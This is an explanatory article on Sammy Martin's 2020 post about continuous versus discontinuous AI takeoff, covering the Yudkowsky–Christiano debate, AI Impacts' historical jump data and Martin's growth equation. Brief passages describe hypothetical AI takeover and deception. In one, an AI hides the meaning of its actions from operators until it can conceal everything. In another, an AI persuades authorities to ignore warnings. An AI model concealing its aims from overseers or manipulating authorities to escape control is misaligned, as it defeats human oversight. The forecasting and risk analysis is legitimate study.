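# Sammy Martin's "Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?" (2020): its arguments, reception and later evidence

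## The dispute Martin surveyed, and what "discontinuous" means

Researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI roughly like today's to AI far beyond human ability. Since at least 2008 they have argued about whether takeoff will be a sudden jump, with little warning in the years before it, or growth that becomes extremely fast without breaking from its earlier trend. Sammy Martin's "Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?" surveys this argument, quoting from blog comments, essays and podcast interviews. He published it on the discussion site LessWrong on 21 February 2020, under the username SDM.

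Martin sided with continuity. Martin thought the older arguments for an "intelligence explosion" still held, but that they showed only that progress must be very fast once AI matches people at everything that matters, which both camps accept. The camps disagree about how progress will go before then. Martin thought that depends on what general intelligence is like, a question the post leaves open.

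Martin was responding to a podcast remark by the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had said that many prominent people no longer pushed the old arguments. This would be worrying if the field had kept its conclusion but replaced the reasons for it. Martin answered that people had lost confidence in a discontinuous jump but still accepted most of the rest of the old arguments.

### The two camps

The argument goes back to a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change, as in the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention helping people make the next. Yudkowsky expected "FOOM", a local surge in capability over weeks or hours, ending with an AI that could quickly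 make advances that would take people decades.

Yudkowsky's main argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) was recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one easier or faster. He compared this to owning a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total collected grows linearly (y = mt), but if the owner reinvests it, growth is exponential (dy/dt = my). Human brains have so far improved technology without technology rewriting the brains, whereas an AI that rewrites itself would improve the intelligence that produces the improvements. Yudkowsky thought the process would then either peter out or explode, because only an improbably exact law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. He gave less weight to a second argument, based on the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and declined to quantify either argument.

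Yudkowsky's position was less strict than the slogan. Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* lists three trajectories that his analysis permits, and in one of them researchers push an AI fairly smoothly to average human ability. Yudkowsky considered that path less likely but could not rule it out. His analysis did exclude smooth progress from there to mildly superhuman ability without an intelligence explosion.

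Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the opposing case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. The world should therefore already be changing drastically before the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano defined takeoff as "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

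At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano described the fast scenario as growth going from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He gave it roughly a 30% chance, so the two camps were closer than they would have been if each were certain of its view.

"Slow" was a misleading word for this. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale but very fast by ordinary standards. Partly for this reason, people had begun to say "continuous" and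 "discontinuous" instead, and Martin used those terms too.

### Martin's definition

Martin calls AI progress discontinuous if it involves a switch to a new growth mode, which would appear on a graph as a step in either AI capability or its rate of change. Growth along a single trend is continuous however steep it gets. This includes hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Martin's example is world output over the past ten thousand years, which fits a hyperbola even though, on a scale of millennia, it seems to explode suddenly with the Industrial Revolution.

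An invented economy makes the point easier to check. Let its output in year t be 1600 / (1600 − t).

| Year | 0 | 800 | 1200 | 1400 | 1500 | 1550 | 1575 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Years since the last doubling | – | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Growth per year | 0.06% | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

A historian with one figure every 500 years would read 1, 1.5, 2.7 and 16, and would go looking for whatever happened between the years 1000 and 1500. Nothing in particular did. Someone with annual figures would see growth of 0.99% in one year and 1.00% in the next, and would never find a year that stood out. By Martin's definition this economy is continuous throughout. It also passes Christiano's test, since output doubles between years 1592 and 1596 and the first one-year doubling does not begin until 1598. (The formula reaches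 infinity in year 1600, so any real economy would have to leave the curve before then.)

Now suppose output jumps from 16 to 64 in the year after 1500. That is a step in level. Suppose instead that output doesn't jump, but annual growth rises from 1% to 20% in 1500 and stays there. Ten years later output is about 99, compared with 18 on the old curve. Martin counts this step in the growth rate as a discontinuity too. It is the kind Martin found in Bostrom's scenario, where growth abruptly speeds up once AI can do every cognitive task a person can, and again once AI does most of the work of improving itself.

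Continuous progress isn't necessarily gentle. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the one a millimetre away.

### Does continuity depend on who is measuring?

One commenter on Martin's post doubted that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress describes anything in the world. The commenter argued that everything is continuous at a fine enough scale, down to the electrons in the chip, while on an evolutionary timescale the passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is nearly instant. On this view, "AI progress" is a variable that somebody has to construct, and whether its graph contains a jump depends on how they define it. The commenter asked what evidence could settle the matter if a program gained total power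 within a millisecond and someone still insisted that the improvement was continuous, only very quick.

Martin conceded much of this. The notion of discontinuity is vague and high-level, and because it concerns whether events continue an existing trend, it "makes much more sense as a way to think about predictions" than as a way to understand the past. For the millisecond case, Martin suggested looking at how the capability had grown. If earlier designs had stopped improving after a few self-improvements while slightly better ones kept improving, there was a threshold, and the progress was discontinuous. If systems near human level had spent a year or two automating most tasks before the final surge, the progress may have been continuous.

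That is a reasonable answer for forecasting, where one has to commit to a trend in advance and can turn out to be wrong, but it leaves open which trend to use. Martin raised this difficulty, quoting the blogger Scott Alexander's view that hyperbolic growth stopped when extra wealth no longer led to more people and so more researchers, and that AI could restart it by letting money buy researchers again. An AI-driven acceleration would then be a return to the old curve when compared with ten thousand years of history, but it looks like a new growth mode when compared with the last several decades of fairly steady growth. People who agree on all the figures could therefore still disagree about whether to call the change discontinuous.

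AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement, though extending the past trend still takes judgment. Katja Grace, who founded the group, explained in a remark quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. A jump during the training of a single system matters to her only if it produces that result.

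Yudkowsky later used the commenter's observation to support his own position. In a line-by-line response to Christiano's essay, published with the conversation that followed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he granted that one can always find some step in a process that is continuous on some level. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. But he objected that smoothness in the technology need not carry over to its effects. In his example, an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will do nothing because it expects them to catch it, while one that can hide everything may act at once. A small increase in the ability to conceal could therefore change the consequences drastically. Martin's definition concerns capability, so this case would count as continuous under it, even though the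 operators might get little warning.

### Steepness and calendar time

Martin treated continuity and speed as two partly independent axes. In June 2020 the post "More on disambiguating 'discontinuity'", whose acknowledgements include Martin, split speed into two axes, making three in total: whether AI progress breaks from its earlier curve, how steep the curve is, and how much calendar time the whole process takes.

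This distinction allows practical questions to be answered separately. A break in the trend would itself warn people, though perhaps too late to be useful, and a steep continuous climb would also alarm them as the world visibly changed. Long, shallow, continuous progress might give the least effective warning, because people could get used to each change as it came. The time available to react depends mostly on how many months or years progress takes, but a continuous path also supplies nearly-as-capable AI systems that could do a lot of safety research in a few months. One company or government would be likely to get beyond everyone else's control if a break came at human-level AI or just before it, while a break some years earlier would hardly matter. If progress is continuous but quick, a few months of secrecy might be enough.

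This also helps resolve a disagreement in the comments under Martin's post. Martin had written that how much calendar time progress takes matters more than whether it is continuous. A reader replied that the reverse is true for choosing research agendas, because discontinuities determine which agendas can work and calendar time has little effect on that. For example, some safety plans use trusted AI systems to help supervise slightly stronger ones, and a large enough jump in capability would make those plans fail no matter how many years preceded it. The reader seems right about research agendas. Martin's claim is more plausible for policy, since institutions need years to act, and the reader allowed that time might matter more there.

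The two sides also disagree about timing. Martin held that, for a given difficulty of the research, continuous progress reaches superhuman AI sooner because half-capable systems speed up the work along the way. Christiano's essay makes the same point under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky called that framing disingenuous. He argued that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach depends on how intelligence scales, which is what the two sides dispute, so one can't compare the two curves by holding that date fixed. In his version of the graph, the slow line starts rising a little before the fast one peaks and reaches its own peak later.

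### World output as the yardstick

Christiano's doubling test is useful because it is clear enough to bet on, and Yudkowsky was happy to take the other side. He mainly expected world output to grow about 5% a year until the world abruptly ends, without ever doubling in four years. He thought output in particular tends to stay on trend, because regulation and slow adoption keep much technical change from showing up in the figures.

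Price indices can also hide large differences in what a technology can do. If AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone, the basket costs 55% of what it did. If AI instead makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs about 50%, so a further thousandfold improvement lowers the index by only about five percentage points.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made the fullest case against using GDP as the yardstick in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, published in December 2020. Kokotajlo, whose conversations had contributed to Martin's post along with other people's, argued that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advancing AI would cause both faster economic growth and the loss of control, but possibly through different capabilities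 and with different delays, so he saw no reason to expect them at the same time. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than workers, along with new factories and years of adoption, whereas steering a political faction might require only one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. An AI with bad aims might not even have to seize anything if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people warning about it.

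Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonial conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear whose institutions would prevail. World output still appeared to follow its ancient trend, and growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy. It is a loose one, since the conquests took centuries and the conquerors were people.

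The argument weakens Christiano's test more than Martin's definition. If AI capability climbed smoothly for a decade, businesses adopted it slowly, and people lost control before the growth figures moved, this would count as a fast takeoff under the doubling test but as continuous progress under Martin's definition. Participants in the debate usually treat the two as one idea, even though they can conflict in cases like this.

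Kokotajlo wanted to judge takeoff by conditions leading up to the point of no return, such as whether there had been warning shots, how aware people were of the risk, and how strange the world had become. He admitted that this meant giving up precise criteria. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. One of his reasons was that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so they could reach the economy before substantially better versions existed. Kokotajlo found this point helpful but did not change his mind. He claimed only that the loss of control could well come before growth accelerated, and he allowed that it might instead come years afterward.

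## The evidence from past technologies, and the LessWrong 2020 Review

In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Martin starts his case for continuity with how technologies usually develop. If people can do something well in a year, he reasons, they can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. Nearly every technology combines many smaller inventions and usually works fairly well without some of them. Each invention may go quickly from not working to working, but the technology as a whole improves smoothly.

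Martin's premise is that most technologies become useful gradually as their component inventions arrive. A machine that combines fifty inventions develops this way if each one adds 2% of the machine's final usefulness as soon as it arrives. If the machine instead does nothing until all fifty are in place, the last invention takes it from useless to fully useful, even though the inventors worked at the same pace in both cases.

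Martin allows two exceptions. Physics may require all the parts to be in place, or so few people may be working on a problem that one team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Because such cases occur, he thinks people who expect a jump face no "colossal burden of proof", and he believes MIRI and Christiano would both accept this starting point. He doesn't think the low-effort exception applies to AI, since general AI would be valuable enough for people to search hard for slightly worse versions of it.

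### Guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons

Martin illustrates the normal case with guns. The earliest were worse than crossbows. The arquebus, in use by the fifteenth century, did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and then rifles followed. Martin cites no history of firearms, and one commenter wondered what he had based this account on, but the outline is right. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, greatly expanded in April 2020) adds a little support. Other guns already fired about as fast as breech-loading rifles, which had looked like a candidate for a jump in firing rate.

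That evidence covers only one invention on one measure. Martin also writes that progress in guns sped up dramatically during the Industrial Revolution without ever being discontinuous. He counts a sudden jump in the growth rate as a discontinuity, so this is true only if the growth rate rose gradually, and he gives no figures to show that it did.

Aircraft are Martin's example of a jump that came mostly from lack of effort. Within a few years the Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out how to control the machine. He adds that there are few useful stages between not flying and flying. The effort was certainly small. Even Samuel Langley, a better-funded rival, had only $50,000 from the US War Department, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903.

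Whether the first aeroplane, in 1903, was a jump depends on the measure. Going from zero to a positive number counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. Every new product does this on its first day, so AI Impacts treats such cases separately. The first aeroplane hardly stands out on a measure with a longer history. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that its top speed was about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners.

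The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly only hundreds of feet, so the jump in transatlantic speed came in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. By then engineers had been improving aircraft for sixteen years and governments had spent heavily on them during a world war, so lack of effort can't explain the jump. Aircraft had gained both range and speed over those years, and once their range passed the 1,600 miles needed for the crossing, all the gains in speed counted towards the Atlantic record at once. Records for airspeed itself contain only one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

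Martin considers nuclear weapons a purer case of physics forcing a jump, because a chain reaction needs many breakthroughs together. He writes that if the Manhattan Project had had uranium centrifuges but no Monte Carlo algorithms to simulate the implosion, it would have been left with "mostly-useless metal". This is wrong, because the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another along a gun barrel and did not use implosion. Its designers trusted this method enough to skip a full test. They needed implosion for plutonium, which would have started reacting too early in a gun. Even the plutonium bombs of 1945 worked without the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer from many random trials. Stanislaw Ulam thought of it in 1946 and developed it with John von Neumann. The project had also abandoned centrifuges and enriched its uranium by other methods.

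The example holds up because of critical mass. A chain reaction dies out unless there is enough uranium to sustain it, so a factory can accumulate enriched uranium gram by gram and have no nuclear explosive until it has enough for a bomb. Nuclear reactions also release so much energy that even a very poor bomb would have been a jump. According to Grace, a thousand years of work had raised the power of explosives from about half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times, so a bomb a hundred times weaker would still have been about 45 times as powerful as TNT.

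So the suddenness came largely from a threshold in one quantity and a new source of energy, and less from the need for many inventions at once. Grace mentions two other possible causes. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, and physicists seem to have realised that such weapons were possible only when they were already worth developing on a huge scale. Whether there was a jump also depends on the measure used, since nuclear weapons did not clearly give more explosive power per dollar than ordinary explosives, though AI Impacts had only weak evidence on cost.

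### AI Impacts' search for jumps

When Martin wrote, AI Impacts was describing the base rate of large jumps as "extremely low" and had verified about five that equalled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. He cited its work as confirming that jumps usually occur where physical facts imply them. AI Impacts published the full results on 13 April 2020, seven weeks after his post, with Kokotajlo as one of four main authors.

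The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, to whom they had offered a bounty. They then chose measures related to each invention, preferring those with historical data. At each data point they extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years ahead of that trend the new result had arrived.

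AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five, so this is a 95-year jump. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if its researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a definite break from it.

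They examined 38 trends, although Grace's announcement also gives the number as 37. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, 15 had a large jump, and 12 (32%) had a large, robust one. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
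| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
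| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps involve crossing the Atlantic, where a new method doesn't count until it can cover the whole distance. The clearest example is the missile, which coasts for most of its flight and so must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to get across. The previous record was 288 knots. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. The first telegraph was a jump only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

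Other cases seem to have resulted more from someone's decision to build something enormous. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up to frighten Parisians, and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Martin had picked guns to illustrate continuity. His claim about physical causes fits the telegraphs, the flight, the missile and the bomb, about half the list. Grace also found that the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

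The distribution of the jumps is more favorable to Martin. Of the 88 jumps of more than ten years, 73 were in 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as product features, such as ship size, which are desirable but aren't the main point of the product. Six trends that came closer to measuring what a product is for had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. One would expect this if sustained effort makes progress smoother, since people try hardest to improve the things they most care about. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace left the effect of effort open.

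### Does the count support "usually continuous"?

The researchers picked trends that they suspected of containing a large jump, so the 32% figure isn't the chance that an ordinary technology will see one. AI Impacts describes it as a loose upper bound for similar trends, though the researchers studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

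The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, and such jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress. A forecast that a technology would stay near its trend in any given year would therefore nearly always be right. This supports Martin's premise as a default for forecasting, but most of the jumps came after 1800, so an average over millennia probably understates the modern rate.

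Martin's claim that the historical record "confirms" the expectation of continuity is too strong. Grace concluded that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". The record also doesn't show that a given technology is unlikely ever to jump, which matters more for AI because a single jump at the wrong moment would be enough.

Some of AI Impacts' jumps would not count under Martin's definition. The sizes of Royal Navy warships grew roughly hyperbolically, and Martin counts hyperbolic growth as continuous. Extending that curve, instead of a line or an exponential, removes all 17 jumps in the navy's own trends and shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s lead from about 400 years to 11 or 13. But the curve would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, while by many measures shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern*.

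On the other hand, AI Impacts did not count sudden changes in the rate of progress as jumps, though Martin would. Grace noticed a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Land speed records had been rising by 1.8 mph a year, and the rate rose to 164 mph a year around the time of the first jet-propelled car, yet no record was ten years ahead of the long-run trend. In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one change in the rate coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming, but Grace called it a quick observation that needed checking.

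### AlexNet

Only two of the trends concerned AI. One was the rating of the best chess program, which had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The other was image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs and helped start the boom in deep learning. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump either, though it had seemed a likely candidate, whether one uses the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

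We can learn little from this result, because the earlier trend covered only two years of contests. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points, and AlexNet brought it down to 16.4%. That is nearly four years of progress in one, or a jump of about three years. A ten-year jump would have required an improvement of 26.4 points, taking the error rate below zero. On the logarithmic scale a ten-year jump was possible, but it would have required an error rate a little under 10%.

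Measuring jumps in years makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. If a technology's performance doubles every two years, it has to improve 32-fold at once to count as a ten-year jump, and about a million billion-fold to count as a hundred-year one. Explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, so a 32-fold improvement would have counted as a 2,500-year jump. An AI system could therefore be far better than its predecessor and still not appear on a list like this one.

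### The 2020 Review

Each year, LessWrong members look back at posts at least a year old and vote on which made a significant intellectual contribution. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, members nominated 400 posts from 2020. The 121 that received at least one written review went on to the final vote, in which 211 members cast 2,877 votes.

Anyone who had registered before 2020 could vote. In the voting guide, *2020 Review*, a score of 1 meant that a post was good, 4 that it was quite important and 9 that it was extremely important. Each voter had 500 points, and a score of n used (n² + n)/2 of them. The three scores therefore used 1, 10 and 45 points, and a voter could give the top score to eleven posts before the system began to scale the votes down.

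There is no known review of Martin's post. The comments under it seem to be reactions from when he published it, and *2020 Review Article*, a survey of the posts that attracted enough votes, does not include it. Without a review, the post could not have entered the final vote. The lack of a review is not evidence about its quality, since 279 nominated posts also went without one.

AI Impacts' April update did receive a review. The reviewer had remembered it for two years as finding almost no discontinuities, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception, and was surprised on rereading it. The reviewer admired its detail but wasn't sure how much it should affect forecasts about AI, since AI might follow the pattern of earlier technologies or be entirely new. *2020 Review Article* mentions the update in one sentence of its history section, as an example of how past cases can ground people's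 models. Kokotajlo's argument about world output is in the section on AI alignment.

The reviewer also thought that researchers had already learned most of what they could about forecasting AI from past trends, and preferred that they move on to other questions. A specialist in such trends disagreed, replying that hardly anyone had studied them, either in universities or on LessWrong.

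## Three reasons AI might be a special case

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* discusses three reasons AI might improve discontinuously even if most technologies improve gradually. AI may be able to improve itself, humans seem to have pulled away from other apes very quickly, and general intelligence may have a threshold, so that a nearly complete system would be far weaker than a complete one. Martin thought that the first two reasons don't show there will be a jump, and that the dispute depends on the threshold.

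### Recursive self-improvement

Both camps expect AI to improve very quickly once it matches people. In 2020, extra effort and computing power improved it much less, so progress would have to speed up a great deal at some point. But that change could be gradual or sudden. To predict a jump, one also has to assume that AI will abruptly become able to improve itself.

Martin saw no reason to assume that. He expected AI that speeds up research a little to come first, then AI that speeds it up considerably, and then AI that speeds it up enormously. He illustrated this by adding a red curve to a graph of AI capability from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's black curve climbs fairly steadily at first, with sharp bends at human level and at the later point where AI does most of the work of improving itself. Martin's red curve is smooth. It steepens well before human level, reaches that level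 sooner, and is about as steep as Bostrom's afterwards.

One reader pointed out that the world might still see little of this. If AI's research ability rose from almost nothing to superhuman within a year, it might spend only a few months being better than an intern but worse than a top team. How strange the world became beforehand would depend on what else AI had automated by then. Martin agreed that a research group might use such a system on its own work before selling anything, and that a group some years ahead could still surprise everyone.

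Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. "Sudden emergence" means a long series of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a jump to extremely capable ones. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* describes this as a discontinuity to AGI (artificial general intelligence) instead of from it. An "explosive aftermath" is very rapid improvement once AGI exists. "Hard takeoff" can mean either. In these terms, Martin argues that self-improvement supports an explosive aftermath but not sudden emergence.

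People hold these views in different combinations. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from a project on modelling AI risk that Martin later worked on, Yudkowsky expects both an intelligence explosion and a discontinuity around human-level AI, while Christiano expects only the explosion. Hanson expects neither, though he expects the economy to start doubling every few weeks or months.

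### MacAskill's charge

Martin used the same distinction to answer MacAskill's worry that researchers had changed their reasons. MacAskill had contrasted Bostrom's sudden explosion in a single system with Christiano's newer picture, in which AI systems gradually gain power while pursuing goals that are easy to measure but not quite what people want.

Martin replied that Christiano had never rejected the older argument. If someone put a superhuman AI into a world with no other AI, Christiano would also expect it to improve itself explosively. That expectation and the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, are together enough to make AI safety worth studying.

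This answer is good on speed but weaker on danger. In Bostrom's scenario, one system gets too far ahead for anyone to stop it, whereas in Christiano's, many small errors build up across a society that depends on AI. Christiano's scenario needs its own premises, for example that people will keep handing decisions to systems they can only partly check. The case for AI risk had therefore changed more than Martin suggested, though an important part of it survived. Garfinkel's distinction also makes the older argument less urgent, because if AGI emerges gradually, people may have plenty of time to deal with the risks before any intelligence explosion.

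### Martin's equation

In June 2020 Martin turned the red curve into a mathematical model in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, which he called very oversimplified:

dI/dt = cI + s · f(I) · I²

f(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(I − A)))

I is the AI's capability and dI/dt is how fast it grows. Bostrom modelled this rate as effort divided by difficulty. Martin took the difficulty to be 1/I because capability, using computing speed as a proxy, had grown exponentially under roughly constant effort. Dividing people's constant effort, c, by 1/I gives cI, which alone would produce exponential growth. An AI that can improve itself adds effort in proportion to its own capability, which gives the I² term. The constant s sets how powerful self-improvement is overall.

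Martin's own addition was f(I), the fraction of an AI's capability that it can usefully apply to improving itself. This fraction rises along an S-shaped curve from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and passes one half at A, the level he identified with AGI. The constant d controls how sharply it rises. If d is infinite, the fraction jumps from 0 to 1 at A, as in Bostrom's scenario. If d is small, even a weak AI can improve itself somewhat.

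Martin set c = 1, s = 5 and starting capability at 1. He scaled time so that capability without self-improvement doubles every 23 years, like the world economy. The table gives the doubling times in years. The last row comes from solving the same equation with a different d.

| Run | d | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement (s = 0) | – | 23 | 23 | 23 |
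| Abrupt | infinite | 23 | 23 | about 1 |
| Gradual | 0.5 | 9 | 4 | about 1 |
| Gradual, with less early help from AI | 2 | 22 | 10 | about 1 |

(Martin wrote that A was 3, but his results fit A = 4. With A = 3, the second doubling in the abrupt run would take only 14 years.)

In the abrupt run, there is no warning in the growth figures. Martin's gradual run passes Christiano's test, with a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, and it reaches A after 13 years instead of 46. But this depends on a generous starting value of 0.18 for f. At that value, AI contributes 0.91 units of effort alongside people's 1 and nearly doubles the rate of progress from the first day, though AI was far from having that effect in 2020.

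With d = 2, AI adds only about 1% at the start. The curve still has no step, but now a one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is over, so the run fails Christiano's test. The amount of warning depends on how much AI helps early on, which is an assumption in this model. In replies to comments, Martin also found that a gradual curve doesn't produce Christiano's slow takeoff by itself, and he suspected that people disagreed about the speed of self-improvement "maybe over orders of magnitude". *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which discusses a much fuller model, also concludes that takeoff could last less than a year without any discontinuity.

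The equation also assumes that improvements don't get much harder as AI gets better. A participant in the discussion *Mathematical models of progress* described a simple model in which intelligence adds to knowledge and knowledge raises intelligence. Growth in that model is slower than exponential if returns to knowledge diminish, exponential if they are constant, and explosive if they increase fast enough. Martin acknowledged that his equation didn't cover the possibility that AI would only lead to faster exponential growth. Dividing f by I would cover it, because the growth rate would then rise smoothly from c to c + s and stay there. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) later argued that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

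### Yudkowsky's reactor

Christiano's essay argued, as Martin did with his red curve, that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. In his published 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't work that way. He compared a nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average with one in which it produces 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while the second has grown about 22,000-fold. He added that the mediocre AI might come only a month before the great one.

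He is right that a small, smooth change in design can turn a process that dies out into one that doesn't. But growth just above the threshold is slow. If each generation is 1.001 times the size of the last, doubling takes about 700 generations. That is quick in a reactor, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but a generation of AI takes longer because it involves research and training. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a critique of equations like Martin's, treats this generation time as the key quantity. It argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten it, which makes growth towards infinity somewhat less likely.

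Christiano expected that when AI took over the work from people, it would be improving at about the same pace as before. Whether the change would feel sudden depends on how long each generation takes and how quickly AI's contribution grows from one to the next. The reactor example doesn't establish either of these.

By then Yudkowsky no longer relied as heavily on self-improvement. In 2017 he said he would now talk about "capability gain" more generally, since Go programs had improved very quickly without anything he would call a self-improving AI. The case for a jump therefore depends more on the arguments from evolution and the nature of intelligence.

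### Human evolution

According to Yudkowsky, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build reactors. In 2008 he took this as slight evidence that general intelligence is like a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or passing on culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore go unused for a very long time. AI developers want their systems to be useful at every stage of development, so they should find such changes earlier. Martin accepted this and compared human intelligence to the aeroplane, which few people worked on until a burst of effort produced rapid gains. He wrote that intelligence then grew "rapidly but continuously". He took this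 claim from Christiano's essay and cited no biology for it, as one reader noticed.

Martin also suggested why so few people had discussed this reply. Critics of AI risk sometimes deny that general intelligence is a meaningful idea or that it gives anyone much power. People arguing against them may have slipped into assuming that evolution had steadily selected for general intelligence all along, though one can compare animals by intelligence without believing that.

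Christiano added that the likelier his explanation seemed before looking at the evidence, the weaker the gap between chimpanzees and humans is as evidence about intelligence. If someone gives his explanation a one-in-three chance, the gap is at most three times as likely with an intelligence threshold as without one. Someone who started out 20% confident in a threshold should then end up no more than about 43% confident. Yudkowsky answered that theories often don't deserve such a high starting probability when they explain away the few awkward cases we have.

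In late 2020, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, split Christiano's reply into two claims. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. The other is that people will continually improve whatever makes AI more capable. He gave the claims probabilities of 50% and 30%. If they are independent and the reply needs both, it has a 15% chance of being right.

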